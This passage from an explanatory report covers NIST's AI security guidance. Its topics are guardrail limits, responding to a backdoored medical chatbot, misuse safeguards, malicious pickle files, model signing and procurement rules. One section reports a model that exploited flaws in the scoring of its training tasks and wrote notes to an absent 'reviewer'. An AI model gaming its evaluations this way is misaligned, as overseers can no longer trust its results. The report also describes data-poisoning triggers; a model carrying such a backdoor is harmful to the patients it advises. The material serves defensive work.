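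His main theorem assumes that prompts can be of any length, that computing power is unlimited, and that the policy forbids infinitely many prompts. He models a guardrail as a checker that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof that the checker can verify. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Choose a number n, and consider the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits".
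2. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since the policy forbids infinitely many prompts, the statement is true for infinitely many of them.
3. Suppose the checker could verify the statement for some forbidden prompt. A program could then search through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and output the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof.
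4. This program consists of a fixed piece of code plus the number n. Writing down n = 1,000,000 takes only 20 bits, so for a large enough n the whole program is shorter than n bits.
5. A program shorter than n bits would then output x, which contradicts the statement. So the checker can never verify any of these true statements.

Vassilev's proof doesn't establish the conclusion that some adversarial prompts will get past any policy. The statement that the checker can't verify is about the length of programs, which has nothing to do with whether a prompt is harmful. A guardrail can also block a prompt when it is unclear whether the prompt is harmful. One that blocked every prompt would be useless, but no adversarial prompt would get past it.

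Vassilev also gives a version for real systems, which limit prompt length. The theorem requires a true statement that the checker can't verify, but one branch of that proof counts the case where the statement about program length is false as satisfying the theorem. Neither version indicates how many harmful prompts would get through or how hard they would be to find.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) considers guardrails that decide which programs an AI agent may run, and argues that no algorithm can block every dangerous program while allowing every safe one. A guardrail can still block every dangerous program if it also blocks some safe ones.

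NIST advises developers to keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails against them, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly. The aim is to make new attacks too expensive for attackers. This advice doesn't depend on the proof, and experiments support it better than the proof does. Vassilev cites one study in which prompt-based attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time.

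### Repairing a flaw

Suppose a nurse notices that the chatbot recommends an unproven remedy whenever a patient's message contains a certain odd phrase.

Under RV.1, the company first confirms the report. It asks the chatbot the same questions with and without the phrase and searches its logs for other patients who received the advice. The search works only if the company has logged the chatbot's inputs and outputs, as Booth and colleagues recommend. The company also tries the phrase on archived versions of the model to find out when the behaviour began.

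Under RV.2, it assesses the danger and chooses a response:

- **Filtering.** The company can block messages that contain the phrase within hours. The behaviour stays in the weights, though, and a similar phrase may still set it off.
- **Rollback.** It can restore an earlier version that passes the test. This loses later improvements and may bring back old flaws, and it won't work if the poison was there from the first stage of training.
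- **Retraining.** It can remove the poisoned documents and train again. This deals with the cause if the company can find all of them, but it may take weeks and a great deal of computing power.
- **Withdrawal.** It can switch the chatbot off. That ends the harm immediately, and the clinics go back to answering questions by phone.

Because patients might follow the advice, the company should probably withdraw the chatbot first, then restore an earlier version if a clean one exists, and retrain after that. A filter alone would be reasonable for a less dangerous flaw. Booth and colleagues suggest being ready to stop using a model at any time and to carry on by other means, so the clinics need to keep enough staff to answer the phones.

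Rolling a model back to an earlier version is easiest before release. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after the model had begun to exploit flaws in the scoring of its work. One sign was that it wrote notes to a "reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The company went back to a version from before the behaviour appeared and changed the training tasks so that the model wouldn't learn the behaviour again.

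RV.3 covers finding the cause. If the company kept its training data, it can search for the phrase, find the pages that contained it, and look for other planted text from the same source. It can then change how it collects data.

Unlike the booking program, the model has no single faulty line to correct. The weights that produce the bad advice also help produce good advice, so retraining may change answers unrelated to the flaw. The company therefore has to repeat its other tests as well, and even then it knows only that the behaviour has disappeared for the inputs it tried.

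### Misuse of a secure model

A company can do all of this well and still have a model that helps someone make a weapon. Nobody has to steal the weights or plant a backdoor, because the user is asking for something the model can already do. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's misuse guidance, NIST AI 800-1, deals with this problem through seven objectives and 20 practices:

| Objective | Practices |
|---|---|
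| 1. Identify the risk | Predict the model's capabilities from similar models; describe who might misuse it and how; estimate likelihood and harm |
| 2. Plan | Match safeguards to expected capabilities; set out resources and timetables |
| 3. Prevent unauthorised access | Assess the risk of theft; maintain security to match |
| 4. Measure | Test for dangerous capabilities; have red teams attack the safeguards |
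| 5. Mitigate before release | Add safeguards; assess the remaining risk; limit or delay release if it is too high |
| 6. Monitor and respond | Watch for misuse; respond to incidents; take reports; protect outside researchers who act in good faith; pay rewards for flaws |
| 7. Disclose | Publish regular reports; share risk practices; report incidents |

The U.S. AI Safety Institute measures a model's marginal risk, which is the danger it adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. If a model would be safe only while its weights stay secret, the institute says the developer should not build it until the risk of theft is under control.

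Safeguards against misuse need testing like any other part of the system. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's human-feedback contractors used its models without the classifiers that block dangerous biological requests. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging of what the classifiers would have flagged, so nobody noticed for nearly a year. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* puts the number of exchanges without the classifiers at about 133 million. The company later searched the transcripts it still had and found no worrying misuse. Following the institute's advice to check misuse detection periodically, including with red teams, might have exposed the gap much sooner.

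Comments on the second draft of NIST AI 800-1 closed on 15 March 2025, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version.

The main objection came from developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and other organisations that promotes open AI, complained that the first draft expected developers to monitor how people use a model and to withdraw access if necessary. The developer of an open model can do neither once people have their own copies. Mozilla (2024) added that the draft put a disproportionate burden on everyone except a few very large companies.

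According to *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, NIST responded in the second draft by giving more weight to marginal risk, adapting the guidelines to open models, and adding advice for other organisations, such as the platforms that host models. These platforms can look for misuse and remove versions altered for harmful purposes, which partly answers the AI Alliance's complaint, but they can't delete copies that people have already downloaded. NIST acknowledges this limit and suggests that developers consider offering a model through an online service first, so that they can see how people use it before they release the weights.

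## What buyers can check and what governments require

Many companies that sell AI products start from a model someone else trained. Suppose the company behind the medical chatbot had downloaded an open-weight model, fine-tuned it on clinics' letters, and sold the result to a federal agency that runs clinics. Booth and colleagues call the model's developer the model producer, the company the system producer, and the agency the acquirer. An attacker could swap or alter the files at either handover, so each recipient has to check what it receives.

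### Checking a downloaded model

The high-priority task PW.4.4 covers the first handover. Before using the model, the company verifies its integrity, provenance and security, then scans and tests it. It does the same for anything else it acquires, including datasets, reward models and adaptation layers (small sets of extra weights that adjust a model's behaviour). In practice, the company would download the model from the developer's own account, because anyone can upload an altered copy under a similar name. It would also compare the files' hashes with the ones the developer published.

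The scan matters because just opening a model file can be dangerous. Developers have long saved models with pickle, Python's standard format for storing objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and these instructions can call functions with inputs that the file supplies. An attacker can therefore add instructions that run operating-system commands to install malware. The malware runs while the model is loading, before anyone has entered a prompt.

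Safetensors, a newer format, has no such instructions. The file starts with a short header that lists the name, shape and position of each block of weights, and the rest is numbers. Task PW.6.1 covers this choice, but only as a low-priority suggestion to consider formats that "reduce or eliminate vectors" for malicious content. The low rating is hard to justify, since changing the format takes little work and removes a class of attack. But a model may still come with separate program files that run on loading, and changing the format doesn't remove a backdoor in the weights.

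*PickleBall* (Kellas, Christou and colleagues, 2025) found that 44.9% of popular models on Hugging Face, the main public repository of models, still used pickle. Loaders that allow only a short list of functions could not open about 15% of those, and the scanners it tested missed some models already known to be malicious. The paper's own tool analyses the software library that produced a model to work out which functions a genuine file would need, and blocks the rest. It rejected every malicious model in the test set and correctly loaded 79.8% of the harmless ones. For the other 20%, a company has to find another version or open the file on an isolated machine.

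### How a signature works

Under PS.2.1, a producer gives buyers a way to check that a release is genuine. Booth and colleagues recommend hashes or digital signatures for the model, its components and its documentation, and signatures for later changes to the model. Signatures give stronger protection than hashes because an attacker who takes over a download page can replace both the model and its hash, but can't produce the developer's signature without the developer's secret key.

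A typical signature for a model works like this:

1. The developer hashes every file and writes the hashes into a list.
2. It hashes the list, and uses its private key to compute a signature from the result.
3. It publishes the model, the list and the signature. Users get the matching public key by a route they already trust.
4. A user checks the signature against the list with the public key, then hashes the downloaded files and compares them with the list.

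In RSA, a common signature scheme, the public key is a pair of numbers, N and e, and the private key is a number d. The signature for a hash h is s = h^d mod N, the remainder after dividing h^d by N. The user checks it by computing s^e mod N, which should equal h. For example, with the toy values N = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, a hash of 4 gives 4^7 = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16, so the signature is 16. The user computes 16^3 = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4, so the signature passes. An altered list would have a different hash and fail. The only known practical way to find d from the public key is to factor N, which is easy for 33 but infeasible for the 600-digit numbers in common use.

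When fine-tuning changes a model's weights, the original developer's signature no longer matches. The company that fine-tuned the model has to sign the new version and keep a record linking it to the original. If the company fine-tunes by adding an adaptation layer, the original weights don't change, and the agency can check the signatures on the weights and the layer separately.

Like a matching hash, a valid signature can't reveal anything that went wrong earlier, such as poisoned training data. In the 2020 SolarWinds attack, intruders inserted malicious code into the company's network-management software before the company signed it, and customers installed infected updates with valid signatures. A valid signature also can't show whether the signer stole the private key.

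Model signing is a recent practice. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model-signing tool in April 2025, and the chipmaker NVIDIA began signing the models in its catalogue that year. Many open-weight models still come with only hashes, so downloaders must rely on the security of the website.

### Passing on a list of components

For the second handover, PS.3.2 adds a record of what went into the product, usually a software bill of materials (SBOM), which is a machine-readable list of components and their versions. For the chatbot, it would list the original model and its hash, the training libraries, and the company's fine-tuning pipeline. Booth and colleagues also suggest that producers consider disclosing where the training data came from. The two main SBOM formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for models and datasets.

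The list is most useful when something goes wrong. If researchers find a backdoor in the original model a year later, the agency can search its lists and learn within minutes which products use that model. But the agency can't easily tell whether a list is complete. The original model may derive from another model that its developer never mentioned, in which case the company wouldn't know to list it.

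Task PO.3.3 can give the agency somewhat better evidence. Under it, a developer sets up its tools to produce records as they run, such as statements about each dataset's integrity and origin. A log entry that a program makes during a check is harder to embellish than a form someone fills in just before a sale, although a dishonest supplier could forge both.

### Dividing the responsibility

Booth and colleagues leave the three organisations to divide the tasks by agreement. For the chatbot, a sensible division might look like this:

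| Job | Model producer | Company | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Checks and documents the original data | Does the same for the clinics' letters | Asks for both records |
| Integrity | Signs the original weights | Verifies them and signs the fine-tuned model | Verifies the company's signature |
| Testing | Tests the original model | Tests the chatbot after fine-tuning | Tests it with its own staff and systems |
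| Flaws | Takes reports and warns users | Watches for warnings and repairs the product | Reports problems and keeps a way to work without it |

The duties in the model producer's column are the hardest for the company to account for. A developer that gives its weights away usually does so under a licence that disclaims any warranty, and it may not know that the company exists. The company can't negotiate an agreement with such a developer, so in effect it has to take on the producer's duties or tell the agency which ones nobody has performed. For example, it can test the original model, but it can't check training data that the developer never released.

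### NIST's unfinished follow-ups

NIST has been working on three documents that would update the guidance or turn it into more specific controls. None appears to have reached a final version by the end of 2026.

In December 2025, NIST published a draft revision of the general framework, *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025). It responds to an executive order of June 2025 and adds two practices. According to NIST's summary, PO.6 has three tasks and covers continuous improvement of security processes. PS.4 has four tasks and covers reliable updates. Suppliers should test updates first and preferably let customers control them. PS.4 isn't specific to AI, but it would suit the chatbot well, because an agency that has tested one version has good reason to decide when to switch to the next.

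NIST planned to finish version 1.2 by 31 March 2026. In mid-April, its project page still listed version 1.1 as final, and NIST does not seem to have published a final version 1.2 since. The Profile reprints the table from version 1.1, so NIST would also have to revise the Profile to add the new practices.

The second project builds on SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, which federal agencies already use. A control overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that an overlay can select controls, modify them, add guidance and fill in values that the catalogue leaves open. For example, control CM-14 requires organisations to block the installation of certain components unless they carry an approved digital signature, and each organisation specifies which components. An overlay could specify model weights. An auditor could then test whether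 an organisation follows a recommendation in the Profile by trying to install an unsigned model.

The planned overlay for AI developers, NIST IR 8605C, would map the catalogue's controls to the Profile and to the draft misuse guidance, NIST AI 800-1. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026) lists it as the fourth of five volumes to be released, after an overview and volumes on using predictive and generative AI. NIST meant to publish drafts of the first two volumes by the end of June 2026 and finish the series in 2027. But in late October, the project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still had only a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline from January 2026. Use of the finished overlay will be voluntary, though an agency could require it in a contract.

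The page has its current title because an executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST renamed the project on 20 October. The change doesn't affect the technical scope, and documents NIST had already issued keep their old wording.

The third document, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (NIST IR 8596; Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), is for organisations that manage the security risks of AI systems or use AI to strengthen their defences. It follows the outcomes in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide to managing security risk, so it would probably help the agency more than the model's developer. NIST released a preliminary draft for comment in December 2025 and still has to publish an initial public draft before the final version.

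### What US agencies must ask suppliers for

US purchasing rules have moved in the opposite direction, from a common requirement towards agency discretion. After the SolarWinds attack, a 2021 executive order led the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to require federal agencies to collect attestations, in which software suppliers declare that they develop their software in line with NIST's guidance. OMB's two memoranda date from 2022 and 2023, before the Profile existed, so this government-wide rule never specifically covered the AI tasks.

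In January 2025, President Biden tried to strengthen the system by ordering the cybersecurity agency CISA to check centrally that suppliers' forms were complete, and by calling for attestations to become part of federal contracting rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach*, 2026). President Trump removed those instructions that June. A separate proposal to put software security into the general contracting rules has been open since 2023, and it is unclear whether it will go ahead.

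On 23 January 2026, OMB rescinded both memoranda. *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026) makes each agency's head responsible for the security of what runs on the agency's network. Agencies must keep a complete inventory of software and hardware and have assurance policies that match their risks. They may still ask for the attestation form or an SBOM, but they don't have to. An agency that writes an SBOM into a contract for a cloud product should ask for one that describes the live system. The memo lists the SSDF as a resource and does not mention AI.

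The agency buying the chatbot can therefore require all of the Profile or none of it, and the next agency may want something different from the company. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that some agencies had already altered the common form, and warns that a supplier that can sign one version may not be able to sign another.

AI contracts now have their own rule, which is mainly about data. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, drafted a clause on safeguarding data in large language models. According to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), the June version would have created duties on data protection, intellectual property and ethical development for contractors that process government data with such models. Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026) reports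 that in August, companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected that the clause might exclude open-source AI. Such an exclusion would have been a serious problem for a company whose product uses an open-weight model.

GSA issued the clause around the start of October, ahead of formal rulemaking. It took effect on 19 October with some of the changes industry had requested, according to Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*.

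Defence contractors will face stricter rules under Section 1513 of the defence policy act for fiscal year 2026, which directs the Pentagon to create a security framework for the AI it acquires and to make contractors follow it. The framework will cover model weights, source code and training data, and will draw on NIST's 800 series, which includes the Profile. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) notes that the Pentagon must weigh the security benefits against any slowdown in AI development.

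The act required a progress report to Congress by 16 June 2026 but set no deadline for the framework itself. The Pentagon's existing certification scheme for contractors began with a provision in the act for fiscal year 2020 and became final only in autumn 2025, so the AI rules could take years.

### European requirements

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those "with systemic risk", to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Signatories state which attackers their security should withstand, including insiders, and commit to measures such as encrypting stored weights and limiting who can access them. These commitments resemble PS.1.3 in the Profile, but a regulator can ask whether the developer has met them.

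The code would do less for a company that downloads a model, because the code's security commitments mostly address theft and stop applying to a model once the developer publishes its weights. After that, the buyer's main concern is whether its copy is genuine and free of tampering.

ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard for the security of AI models and systems, addresses that concern better. Its 13 principles run from design to the end of a system's life, so they cover the deployment and maintenance that the Profile leaves out. The standard also separates mandatory provisions from recommended ones and assigns them to roles such as developers and system operators, which is close to the clear division that IBM requested from NIST. A company can adopt the standard voluntarily, and a buyer can require it in a contract.

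### Binding rules or flexible ones

The SolarWinds breach is the main argument for common, binding requirements. One supplier's weak development process exposed many customers at once, and no customer could have found the problem by inspecting its own copy. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* describes the attestation form as an attempt to give the government a standard way to judge such suppliers. A common rule also means that small agencies don't have to design their own and suppliers don't have to answer a different questionnaire for each customer. Custom forms have since returned, which suggests that flexibility can add paperwork as well as remove it.

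Vought argues that the old system "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments" and neglected hardware. The first complaint has some merit. Suppliers attested to their own practices, and even Biden's plan for central checks concerned whether the forms were complete, so a supplier could comply without writing more secure software. Risks also differ between buyers, since a chatbot that gives out clinic opening hours doesn't need the same controls as one that advises patients on medicines. A detailed rule for AI could also be out of date before an agency had finished applying it.

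But Vought offers no measurements showing that the attestations failed, and the government dropped the plan for central checks within five months, too soon to learn much from it. Weak checking can also justify better checks as well as fewer requirements.

The choice probably shouldn't be the same for every task. A computer can verify a signature, a file format or the presence of a component list in seconds, with little work for an honest supplier, so these would be reasonable minimum requirements for any agency. Judging whether a company has looked hard enough for poisoned data takes expertise and depends on how the agency will use the model. An agency could start refusing pickle files immediately, but if it required every model to be free of backdoors, it would mostly receive assurances that neither it nor the supplier could verify.
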